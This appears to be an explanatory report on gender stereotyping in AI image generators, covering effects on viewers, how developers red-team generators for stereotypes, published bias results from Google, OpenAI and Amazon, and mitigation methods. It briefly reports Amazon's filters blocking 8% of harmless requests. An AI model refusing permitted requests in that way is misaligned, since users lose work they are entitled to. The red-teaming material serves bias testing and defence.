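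Small effects could add up over years of seeing similar pictures. Kay and colleagues draw on cultivation theory, which was developed to explain how television gradually shapes viewers' picture of the world. But the effects could also fade within hours, since people meet real doctors and see many other pictures of them. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often showed more explicit sexism. That fits a build-up over time, but it is weak evidence that the pictures caused the sexism, because frequent users may differ from other people in many other ways.

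The experiments also tested adults. Glickman and Sharot are particularly concerned about children, whose ideas are easier to change. Sim and colleagues cite research that found the stereotype linking brilliance with men in children as young as six.

### Which skews to test first

Teaching materials deserve the most attention, because students are often learning about a job for the first time, and the hiring experiments suggest that pictures influence people most when they know little else about a job. This applies to adult students too. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hartley and Fisher (2025) generated 1,200 pictures of doctors across 30 specialties to compare them with the doctors training in the UK, and they warn that such pictures could reinforce gender stereotypes in medical education. A student who has never met a pathologist may be more easily influenced than one deciding whether to become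 a family doctor, though none of these studies tested this on medical students.

Advertising and stock pictures come next, mainly because thousands of people may see a single picture, and some will see similar ones every day. Recruitment advertising is a special case because people see it while they are deciding where to apply. A tester could write prompts for these uses, such as "a careers poster about engineering for a primary school", instead of asking only for "an engineer".

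Within each use, developers should fix prompts that nearly always produce one gender before those with a modest skew. For example, a prompt for engineers that never produces a woman should come before a prompt for doctors that produces women 40% of the time. This is because the experiments with clear effects mostly compared heavily skewed pictures with balanced ones or none. For familiar jobs, the equation from Kay and colleagues implies that a ten-point change in the share of women shown would change a viewer's estimate of the real share by only 0.7 points.

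## How do developers red-team an image generator for stereotypes?

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Google each knew that their new image generator produced gender stereotypes. OpenAI let a few hundred people use DALL·E 2, while Google did not release the first Imagen. Red-teaming has become more organised since then, but developers still have to decide what to do about the stereotypes they find.

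### Two decisions in 2022

OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2 in February 2022, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main recommendations was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed, and at first only about 400 people had access, including employees, board members, academics and artists. Some of the testers told WIRED that they had also advised releasing DALL·E 2 without the ability to generate faces. That would have prevented most portraits, stereotyped or not. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still avoiding photorealistic faces after users had generated three million images.

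OpenAI published some of the stereotypes in a document on the system's risks. Its examples included lawyers shown as men and flight attendants shown as women. VICE's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* cited others from the same document, such as "CEO", which produced only white-looking men in suits, and "personal assistant", which produced women. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happened, and OpenAI called its analysis preliminary.

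Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a limited release of DALL·E 2 would reveal problems nobody could predict. He also said some researchers were excited to release it because competitors were catching up. Vox objected that finding unknown problems was a weak reason to launch when OpenAI already knew about the bias. Early users did flag biased images during the preview, and OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says this feedback informed a later change.

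Google announced Imagen that May but released neither the code nor a public demo, because its researchers worried about misuse and about the web images they had used for training. They also reported that Imagen's pictures of people at work tended to follow Western gender stereotypes. Keeping the model private protected the public from those pictures but also prevented outsiders from testing it, so the early independent studies covered DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion instead.

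### How a campaign runs

OpenAI has used outside red teams for its major models ever since. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a campaign. Staff first list what they don't know about the model, then look for people who can find out. They gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but were more interested in people with experience of misleading images, bias and representation for DALL·E 3. They may also want a mix of ages, genders, countries and languages.

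Testers divide their time between stereotypes and other risks. In its report on DALL·E 3, OpenAI lists bias and representation as one of four areas for red-teaming, alongside weapons, disinformation and sexual images. It adds that red-teaming isn't meant to assess every risk comprehensively.

The developer also has to choose which version to test. An early checkpoint shows what the model does without safeguards, but the findings may be out of date by launch. A nearly finished version is closer to what users will get, but leaves less time for changes. Developers can use both, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-4o in 2024, before the model could generate images for users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, 10 testers worked on early checkpoints and 30 on a version with some safeguards. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and the iPhone app in the fourth.

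Ahmad and colleagues describe three kinds of interface for testers. Testers can use the API to send many prompts automatically, or use the ordinary product to see what users will experience. OpenAI has also built special platforms that can display several outputs side by side. This is especially useful for finding stereotypes, because a tester who sees one lawyer at a time may not notice that all of them are men.

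Before starting, testers receive a briefing on the model, its safeguards, the main risks to explore and how to record what they find. If OpenAI wants to find unfamiliar problems, it leaves the instructions open. Otherwise it may specify the topics and the kinds of user to imitate. Its sample questions about bias concern decisions on hiring, education and credit, which suit a chat model better than an image generator. A briefing for image testers could include questions about who appears when the prompt doesn't specify a gender, who seems to be in charge, and who is doing the work.

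### From "a CEO" to less obvious prompts

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a possible real-world harm and working backwards to how it could come about. Suppose the harm is a school display that makes engineering look like a job for boys. A tester would write what a teacher might type, such as "a poster of children building a bridge", and look at which children are building and which are watching. Red teamers don't need to spend much time on the prompt "a CEO", because almost every standard test already includes it.

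Testers can also go beyond the standard list by adding a second person to the prompt. Microsoft used its prompt about a secretary and a boss to show how a neutral request can produce women as secretaries and men as bosses. A tester could remove the job titles and ask for "two colleagues, one explaining a budget to the other". If the man still does the explaining, the generator associates men with authority as well as with the word "boss".

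Some prompts that reveal stereotypes have nothing to do with work, so a list of occupations would not include them. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless requests, especially pictures of women. One of the prompts described "an individual" enjoying a picnic in the park, with snacks on a checkered blanket.

Testers can also use software to produce more prompts, as in the automated prompt search described earlier. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) starts with prompts written by people and uses a program to expand them. The paper argues that fully automated methods tend to produce repetitive prompts that don't sound like real users and don't reflect a wide range of backgrounds.

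*PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives the software a persona, an imagined person whose point of view it adopts when writing prompts. This can introduce stereotypes, for example if the prompts rely on assumptions about what "a working mother" would ask for. The paper therefore advises describing a persona's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of a group's supposed traits. It also warns that a persona only approximates a real person's perspective and can't replace it.

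### Recording and grading a finding

OpenAI asks its testers to record the prompt, the output, the type of problem, how serious it is and why they think so. Microsoft's AI Red Team records the system, the person the tester was imitating, the steps, the weakness and the likely impact. That person can be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the format suits tests for stereotypes. The table combines the two approaches in an invented record.

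| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Image generator in the chat app, with version and date |
| Person imitated | Office worker making a slide |
| Steps | Sent "a secretary talking to a boss" 50 times with safeguards on |
| Result | 41 of 50 pictures show a male boss and a female secretary |
| Weakness | Generator assigns gender by role |
| Impact | Training materials show women only as assistants |
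| Severity | Medium, because the prompt is common and users may not notice |

Testers need many pictures to tell a stereotype from chance. If a generator chose each person's gender at random with equal odds, about a quarter of its pictures of a boss and a secretary would show a male boss with a female secretary. A tester who looked at 12 pictures would find at least one 97% of the time, so a single example is almost no evidence of a stereotype. Finding 41 in 50 pictures would be very strong evidence, because chance would produce only about 12 or 13.

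When a tester tries many prompts, some can produce lopsided results by chance. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts for single portraits and generates four pictures from each. Even a perfectly balanced generator would return four pictures of the same gender for about six of the prompts. If the tester reports only those six, the generator will look biased. Before recording a finding, the tester should run the prompt again and count only the new pictures.

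After a campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each finding and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. A picture of a male boss and a female secretary breaks no ordinary content rule, so staff have to make that decision before they can call it a failure. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies the problem, and the product team is responsible for fixing it.

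### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A red-team campaign is slow and expensive, so developers try to reuse its findings. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3. Testers had found weaknesses involving misleading images, self-harm and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. OpenAI took some of the testers' prompts and had GPT-4 write similar ones. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether ChatGPT refused each request or rewrote it acceptably.

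OpenAI took the prompts for its internal tests of DALL·E 3, including its bias test, mainly from preview users and GPT-4. The bias test checked whether ChatGPT added details of gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and how often it chose each group. The test was quick to run because nobody had to label faces, but it checked only the instructions that ChatGPT sent to the image model. If ChatGPT asked for a woman and DALL·E 3 drew a man, the test would still count a woman.

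In 2025, OpenAI turned red-team conversations about GPT-4o's images into automated tests that gave two scores, one for forbidden content and one for needless refusals. To cover its policies more thoroughly, OpenAI also used software to write thousands more conversations and added prompts based on real-world use.

A generator that always draws chief executives as men could get full marks on both scores, because each portrait is allowed and the system never refuses to draw one. This is probably why OpenAI measured bias separately, by comparing many pictures from the same prompt.

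Testers can judge some pictures individually because the prompt has a right answer. OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o changed the race of people in prompts such as "the founding fathers", whose race is a matter of historical record. Testing for over-correction, such as a Black founding father, is therefore easier to automate than testing for stereotyping, which shows only across many pictures, as when too many of the doctors are men.

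OpenAI still tests its safeguards with prompts written specifically to break its policies, according to *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, which warns that the results don't show how often such prompts occur in practice. The results are even less informative about what happens when a user innocently asks for a picture of a doctor.

A developer could turn a stereotype that a red teamer found into a repeatable test. If the stereotype were a male boss with a female secretary, the developer could write 20 versions of the prompt with different rooms, tasks and pairs of jobs, and generate 100 pictures from each. The score would be the share of pictures in which a man has the senior role and a woman the junior one. If the developer withheld half of the prompts from the training team, it could check whether a later improvement extended beyond the prompts the team had worked on. Labelling the pictures would take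 the most work, because labelling software needs careful checking on scenes with two people.

### Google's four kinds of evaluation

Google divided its testing of Imagen 3 among several groups, with red-teaming as one of four kinds of evaluation.

| Evaluation | Who runs it | Purpose | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Google, using tests designed internally | Improve the model during training | The modelling team gets quick feedback |
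| Assurance | A separate group at Google | Provide evidence for the release decision | Reviewers see the results, and developers get the main findings |
| Red-teaming | Specialist teams and recruited participants | Find new kinds of failure | New failures inform safeguards and the other tests |
| External | Paid independent groups | Find gaps in Google's own testing | Groups give Google their reports, prompts and the model's responses |

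This arrangement lets teams measure how often a problem found by red teamers occurs. If a red teamer noticed that the generator always showed women in laboratories assisting men, the development team could write a test for that pattern, and the assurance group could write another with prompts the developers hadn't seen. Google told its red teamers to look for harmful stereotypes and historical inaccuracies as well as policy violations, so finding such a pattern would have been part of their job.

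The assurance group also looked for problems that its test of 140 professions might miss. For example, it checked whether pictures matched the demographic group that the prompt named or that the historical or cultural setting implied. This was closer to red-teaming than to counting, although a separate team did it as part of the release review.

The outside groups had the most freedom, but Google chose them for expertise in subjects ranging from societal to chemical and nuclear risks, which doesn't guarantee that any of them tested pictures of people at work. Their independence matters more because Google's summary of Imagen 3 describes the participants it recruited for red-teaming as internal.

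### Public exercises

Companies choose their own testers, and many of the results stay private, but public exercises let other people take part. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that ran from July to October 2023, in which anyone could look for harmless-looking prompts that produced harmful images. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted at least one example.

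Each participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each one. After choosing a harmful picture, the participant described the harm and the group it affected. Five professional safety raters then judged each of the 1,518 submissions. For half of the submissions, participants said they had used no particular trick.

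| Type of harm | Marked by participants | Marked by at least one rater | Marked by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent images | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Raters usually agreed with participants about sexual images but hardly ever about stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly affect what they consider a stereotype. The competition's format may also explain the disagreement. A participant who typed "a CEO" could get 12 pictures, all of men, and submit one, but the raters would see only a man in a suit. They would have needed all 12 pictures to judge the submission fairly.

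The competition's scoring may have discouraged participants from looking for stereotypes. They earned points when raters judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. If raters rarely considered a stereotyped picture unsafe, participants would have scored more points by looking for nudity. A competition about stereotypes could let participants submit a set of pictures and award points if the pattern reappeared in a new set.

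Red-teaming exercises in several languages have mostly tested text models. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together people from nine Asian countries to test language models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. Gender was the largest category among the biased answers they confirmed. UNESCO and Humane Intelligence published a guide in 2025 to help organisations without technical staff run similar exercises on gender bias. Image generators also need testing in several languages, because translating "a nurse" into a language with grammatical gender can add a gender that the English prompt leaves out.

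### Who notices a stereotype

Open recruitment doesn't ensure a representative group. Based on visits to the competition's website, Quaye and colleagues estimate that 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. One participant supplied about 37% of the submissions. The researchers analyzed only a sample of that person's prompts, but that couldn't reveal problems that people who didn't take part would have noticed. *Adversarial Nibbler* also left the final decision on what counted as a stereotype to professional raters, who were probably less diverse than the participants.

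*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that people targeted by a stereotype should help test for it, because the choice of testers affects whose standards the test applies. The paper is about language models, but the argument also makes sense for pictures. A woman who works as an engineer might notice that the woman in a generated picture of a workshop is holding a clipboard while the men use the tools. A tester who only counted women would record that picture as a success.

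Taking part in red teaming can be unpleasant, however. The paper cites earlier research in which red teamers felt the AI was testing them. Ahmad and colleagues warn that psychological harm is especially concerning for people from marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

The work can also change who stays on a team. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on red teamers' own accounts, found that the mental strain was particularly severe for people who labeled graphic images and videos. One participant described a team that started with more men than women. Men who said they were uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and managers gave the tasks to women, whom they considered more "stable". A developer that checked its red team's gender balance only at the start would miss this change.

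Developers could make these gaps easier to see by describing their testers and what each group examined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviews real exercises, including the question of what risks each one might have missed. To help answer that question for an image generator, developers could state how many testers looked for gender stereotypes, which languages they used, and whether they saw one picture at a time or a whole set.

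## What have developers' own tests found?

The most detailed results that developers have published are Google's for Imagen 3, from 2024, and OpenAI's for GPT-4o's image generation, from March 2025. Both models drew women more often than their predecessors did but still drew mostly men. These results don't cover the companies' newer generators, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

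### Imagen 3

Google's model development team tested with generic prompts for people, while a separate assurance group tested 140 professions, with 100 images for each. The gender split for professions covers only images with a confident gender label, and Google doesn't say how many images it excluded.

| Prompts | Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Figures perceived as feminine | 32.7% | 37.5% |
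| Generic | Homogeneous output rate for gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| 140 professions | Figures perceived as feminine | 30% | 36% |
| 140 professions | Feminine figures who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| 140 professions | Masculine figures who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

On generic prompts, the homogeneous output rate fell by more than two thirds, but the share of women rose by less than five percentage points. Both can be true because one woman is enough to stop an otherwise all-male set of images from counting as homogeneous. If all the prompts that stopped being homogeneous had previously returned only men, and nothing else changed, those prompts would now show about 14% women on average. The real figure is probably higher, since some prompts that used to return only women would now include men.

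The age results look worse than the gender results. About 5% of the people Imagen 3 pictured at work were women who looked 35 or older, and about 26% were men who looked that old, based on multiplying the published shares together. For Imagen 2, the figures were about 2% and 25%. Older women were almost three times as common in Imagen 3's images as in Imagen 2's, but there were still about five older men for each older woman.

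Part of that age gap could come from the jobs in which Imagen 3 showed men and women. If it drew women mainly as flight attendants and men mainly as judges, the women would look younger on average even if men and women in the same job looked the same age. Google had 100 images per profession, enough to check this for many of them, but it published only totals. It also didn't publish the list of professions, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the images would show women if they matched the real workforce.

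### GPT-4o's image generation

OpenAI tested prompts about individuals, such as "a happy person", and about groups, such as "three construction workers". It ran each prompt 20 times and did the same with DALL·E 3 for comparison.

| Prompts | Model | Men | Women | Entropy | Prompts with more than one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL·E 3 | 86% | 14% | 0.17 | 35% |
| Individuals | GPT-4o | 79% | 21% | 0.27 | 46% |
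| Groups | DALL·E 3 | 61% | 35% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Groups | GPT-4o | 56% | 44% | 0.95 | 100% |

The shares for DALL·E 3's groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI says it scaled its figures to 100%. OpenAI doesn't explain the missing 4%, but that gap is too small to change the overall result.

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on every measure, but OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's outputs still favoured men. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 100 prompts about individuals, a rise from 35% to 46% could be due to chance, though that would be less likely if both models were given the same prompts.

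Gender also improved less than race. The share of individual prompts that produced more than one race rose from 52% to 85%. OpenAI used seven racial categories, which makes a mix more likely than with two genders, but this was also true for DALL·E 3.

### What the entropy score implies

The entropy of 0.27 is more informative than the 79% share of men. A pooled split of 79% to 21% would have an entropy of about 0.74, so 0.27 is probably an average over prompts, most of which produced images heavily skewed towards one gender. OpenAI did not report this; it is inferred from the published figures.

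The 54% of prompts that returned only one gender scored 0, so the 46% that returned more than one must have averaged about 0.59 to bring the overall average to 0.27. A prompt that returns 17 men and three women scores 0.61, so even the mixed results were typically lopsided.

Some prompts, at least roughly one in ten, must also have returned mostly women. If men had been at least half of the figures for every prompt, then with an average entropy of 0.27, women could have been at most about 11% of the total, but OpenAI reported 21%. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts returned mostly women, but independent studies suggest they probably included nurses and carers.

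Groups were more balanced, with an average of 0.95. That is so close to the maximum that at most about one group prompt in ten can have been as lopsided as 89 to 11. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had chosen to show more diverse groups when a prompt didn't specify who was in them, and it may have kept that policy for GPT-4o. Someone who asks GPT-4o for three doctors will probably get both men and women, even though someone who asks for one doctor may get a man nearly every time.

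### Two opposite reports on DALL·E 3

OpenAI reported in 2023 that people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be women, but in 2025 it reported that 86% of the individuals the model drew were men. The two reports used very different tests.

| | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Early users' own requests, which could state a gender | Test prompts that stated no gender |
| System | Early version, before OpenAI retuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting | DALL·E 3 behind a chat model, with no version given |
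| Images counted | Pictures of people from the trial | 20 runs of each prompt |
| Result | Mostly women | 86% men for individuals, 61% for groups |

The difference in prompts is the most likely explanation. If many early users asked for princesses or fashion portraits, most of the people in their pictures would be women even if the generator had no bias. A prompt list with many jobs would shift the results toward men, so the same generator could produce mostly women for one set of prompts and mostly men for the other.

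This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the 2023 report also says that DALL·E 3 leans female "by default". Its evidence is a chart of the early users' pictures and a few sample portraits of veterinarians, so this may be the same finding stated more broadly. OpenAI added that the skew resembled DALL·E 2's, but Naik and Nushi got 70% men from DALL·E 2 with neutral prompts such as "a person". OpenAI's description and an outside count therefore disagree for that model too.

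OpenAI retuned the prompt rewriting after the early users' trial and before launch, which could have reduced the number of women. OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriting on how well they followed its guidelines. Retuning ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, while adding a second rewriting step, by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores combine several tasks and are meaningful only relative to each other, so they don't show how many women the rewriting added or removed. But the retuning was meant to make descriptions more diverse, so it is unlikely to have produced 86% men by itself.

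Labelling errors are an even less likely cause. If DALL·E 3 had drawn equal numbers of men and women in the 2025 test, the labeller would have had to misread about 72% of the women as men to get a result of 14% women. Even DeepFace did better than that on most sets of generated faces.

OpenAI could resolve most of this conflict by publishing how many of the early requests stated a gender. It could also run the 2025 prompts on DALL·E 3 with rewriting switched on and off. Its 2025 bias results don't mention the earlier finding. Independent studies don't resolve the conflict either. In a very small test, Raza and colleagues got mostly women as chief executives from DALL·E 3, while *The Digital Mirror* found very few women even in gender-balanced jobs.

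### Why Google's and OpenAI's scores can't be ranked

Google and OpenAI measured different things in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable. Imagen 3 returned more than one gender for 84.5% of its generic prompts, while GPT-4o did so for 46% of its prompts about individuals.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System | Imagen 3 as a model, before testing inside products | GPT-4o's built-in generator |
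| Prompts | Generic people; 140 professions | Individuals and groups, with some jobs |
| Images per prompt | Not stated for generic prompts; 100 for professions | 20 |
| Labels | Classifiers; the split for professions uses only confident labels | Automated, with no labelling software named |

The choice of prompts affects the results most. A company whose list contains more construction workers and fewer "happy people" will report more men and more prompts with homogeneous results. In Google's tests on generic prompts, Imagen 3 produced a slightly larger share of people who looked 30 or younger than Imagen 2 did (58.2% against 55.6%). On the 140 professions, the share who looked under 35 fell from about 73% to 69%, calculated from the published figures. The age cut-offs differ slightly, but a company comparing these two models could report that the people in the images had become either younger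 or older, depending on the prompts it used.

The number of images also affects the score, and Google's would look better with more than 20 per generic prompt. Neither company publishes its full prompt list, so an outsider can't rerun one company's test on the other's model.

Each company's scores can show only whether its new model did better than its old one on the same test. Comparing companies requires testing their models on the same prompts. Contreras did this with later or closely related models and found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 differed only on jobs without a strong gender stereotype.

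### Amazon's near-perfect balance

The most balanced results come from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, whose document *Amazon Titan Image Generator* covers the version current in December 2024. In a test of prompts for retail products, 52% of the faces were women's and 48% were men's. In a separate test of 14 occupations, nine had a gender disparity below 5%. The worst result was for housekeepers, 99% of whom were depicted as women.

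AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas*, which describes a newer generator as of July 2025, reports a disparity below 5% for all 14 occupations. It also repeats the 52% and 48% figures for retail products in almost the same words. The two generators may have scored the same, or Amazon may have carried over the older figures. In both documents, Amazon says it designed the generator to give diverse results without aiming for a particular distribution.

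Amazon doesn't define "disparity" or give the number of images. If disparity means the difference between the women's share and the men's share, the result for Nova Canvas is surprisingly good. If a generator were equally likely to show a woman or a man in each image, the two shares would be within five points of each other in only about 38% of 100-image samples. With 100 images per job, the chance of this happening for all 14 jobs would be about one in 700,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take more than 3,000 images per job. Amazon may have used samples that large, or something in the product may balance the genders more evenly than chance would.

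The choice of jobs is another reason for caution. Bloomberg also tested 14 jobs in 2023, and its list included every job that Amazon names, including judge, cashier and housekeeper. Amazon may simply have adopted a well-known test, but a developer can improve its results on a public list of jobs without improving them for other jobs.

Contreras's test is a useful check because its prompts were private. Of the 49 pictures Nova Canvas produced for stereotyped jobs, 31 showed the stereotypical gender. A generator balanced in every job would match the stereotype that often only about 4% of the time, so Nova Canvas probably kept a mild stereotype on jobs outside Amazon's list. But with so few pictures, the result could still be due to chance, and Contreras found no significant difference between the male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. Titan showed a much stronger pattern in the same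 test, with 32 of 41 pictures matching the stereotype. This fits Amazon's own report that five of Titan's 14 jobs were out of balance.

Amazon also tested whether Titan could draw people of a particular age, gender or skin colour on request. Its filters blocked 8% of these harmless prompts. Amazon advises customers to state the traits they want, but some who do will get no picture. For Nova Canvas, Amazon instead reports that it blocked 97.3% of the bias in a set of red-team examples of stereotyping and hate. That score measures how well Nova Canvas stops offensive material, not who appears when someone asks for a doctor.

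Nova Canvas is now an older product too. AWS's developer reference page, *Nova Canvas*, lists its end-of-life date as 30 September 2026.

### Microsoft, Adobe, Meta and Stability AI

Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) reports no figures on gender. It gives a score of 1201 for portraits, up from 1095 for the previous model, but this measures which pictures human raters preferred, so a generator could earn a high score while drawing every chief executive as a man. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), published in September, has no gender figures either.

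Adobe has described its testing without giving gender scores for a named product. In a slide presentation, Adobe (2024) compared the gender diversity of two image generators but called them only "Image Model A" and "Image Model B", so readers can't tell whether either was a version of Firefly. Adobe's *Building with everyone is just building better* acknowledges that early Firefly models reinforced stereotypes. In Marketplace's *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* (2023), Adobe's Alexandru Costin said Firefly produces gender-diverse content to represent the population fairly. That is a goal, and readers would need test results to know how closely Firefly meets it. Adobe also told Semafor that it tests outputs extensively to make sure they match the real world.

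Meta and Stability AI don't appear to have published comparable gender scores. Outside researchers have supplied some of the missing data for Stability AI, because anyone can download many versions of Stable Diffusion and generate thousands of pictures. That is harder with Meta's Muse Image, which The Decoder reports is available through Meta's own apps and website. Outsiders who test it there can't separate the effects of the image model from those of the software around it.

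## What can a developer change when a test finds stereotyping?

A developer whose generator draws nearly all engineers as men can change the training data, the trained model or the product built around it. Changing the data requires more training but affects everyone who uses the model, whereas changing the product is quicker but affects only that product's users. Any of these changes can also make the generator fail at requests it used to handle, such as one for a woman engineer.

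### The training data

Many stereotypes come from the captioned images a generator is trained on, and a developer can make them worse when filtering those images. OpenAI found this with DALL·E 2, as *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains. It used image classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of training images, and tuned them to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if they also removed harmless pictures. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break any rule.

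To see what the filters had done, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on all the images and one on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the filters may have removed more images of women than of men because the original images showed women in sexualised ways more often, because the classifiers were biased, or both.

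OpenAI measured the loss by counting words in the captions. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That seems too small a change to remove nearly all the women from pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than of others, or OpenAI, which published no counts of the images, may have looked at only a few pictures of chief executives.

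OpenAI then reweighted the pictures that were left. It explained the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, cats end up outnumbering dogs two to one. Counting each remaining dog twice during training restores the balance. For the real dataset, nobody had to name the groups. A classifier estimated how likely each picture was to have come from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, and OpenAI used

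weight = P(unfiltered) ÷ P(filtered)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up the broad kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. A stronger classifier might have learned to copy the filter exactly.

With the weights applied, the changes in "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% in either direction. After further training with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a problem. But the unfiltered model also drew mostly male chief executives, so reweighting corrects only the imbalance that the filter added.

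For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. OpenAI says this reduced the model's bias against drawing women, but it gives no figure. Other developers can repeat OpenAI's caption count, which took only a few minutes. The count misses pictures whose captions don't mention gender, so it is still worth training small models with and without the filter and comparing the pictures they generate.

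Balancing the training images may not be enough, because part of the skew can come from the software that processes the prompt. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) examined Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses CLIP to process prompts. CLIP represented images of men as more similar to images of science and engineering, and images of women as more similar to images of the arts and caregiving. CLIP was trained on a different collection of images, so rebalancing Stable Diffusion's own training set wouldn't remove those associations.

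The same study compared the generator's pictures with LAION's for about 150 occupations. The skew was stronger in the generated pictures for 56% of the occupations, about the same for 22% and weaker for the other 22%. These figures can't show which component added the skew. The researchers used CLIP to find the LAION images, so CLIP's bias may have affected the comparison.

### The trained model

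A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a model to bring the mix of people in its pictures closer to a chosen target. Gender bias fell significantly even when they adjusted only five "soft tokens", which are learned numbers that work like extra words in the prompt. The target can also be uneven. In one test they aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race.

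Guidance steers each picture as the model generates it, without changing the model itself. Fair Diffusion, a method proposed by Friedrich and colleagues, pushes each picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. It chooses the direction at random, and developers can adjust the odds to change the target share of women. With even odds, the median share of women was between 46% and 54%, both for jobs that Stable Diffusion had skewed towards men and for those it had skewed towards women. Some individual jobs stayed off target, and "dishwasher" was one of the hardest because the model often drew the machine instead of a person.

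Random draws are also unreliable over a few pictures. With even odds, ten draws produce five women and five men only about a quarter of the time. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the draw with a running record. It groups similar prompts, counts the men and women already generated for each group, and steers the next picture towards whichever gender is underrepresented so far. The record stores users' prompts in numerical form, which the researchers acknowledge is a privacy concern.

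FairGen was compared with other methods on prompts about work, health care, sport and other subjects, many of which described a whole scene. These are the gender results for Stable Diffusion 2. A lower bias score is better, and a higher match score means the pictures fit the prompts more closely.

| Method | Bias score | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.734 | 0.276 |
| Adding a gender to the prompt | 0.508 | 0.247 |
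| Fine-tuning, as in Shen and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.228 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.714 | 0.260 |
| FairGen | 0.231 | 0.270 |

Fine-tuning cut the bias score by more than half, but its images matched the prompts least well. Fair Diffusion barely reduced bias, although it had cut it by 34.5% on simpler prompts, so a developer that tested it only on "a photo of a firefighter" would have overestimated how well it works.

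The formula that Kang and colleagues give can't produce a score above 0.5 for two genders and an even target, so the reported scores must use a different scale. They are therefore better for ranking the methods than for working out how many women each one drew. FairGen had an advantage because part of it had trained on other prompts from the same collection, but it still came first on the simpler set, which it hadn't trained on.

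Retrieval gives the generator photographs of real people to imitate. *FairRAG* (Shrestha, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches about 330,000 photographs for ones that fit the prompt, then picks a set with varied ages, genders and skin tones. The generator uses one of those photographs to guide each new picture. Across 80 prompts, mostly for jobs, the average entropy for gender rose from 0.273 to 0.800, while the time per picture rose only from 2.8 to 3 seconds.

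The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which was to add a sentence such as "This person is 55-year old, dark-skinned, female" to the prompt. This balanced gender almost as well as FairRAG, with an entropy of 0.766. However, they found the pictures less realistic, and FairRAG did much better on skin tone and age.

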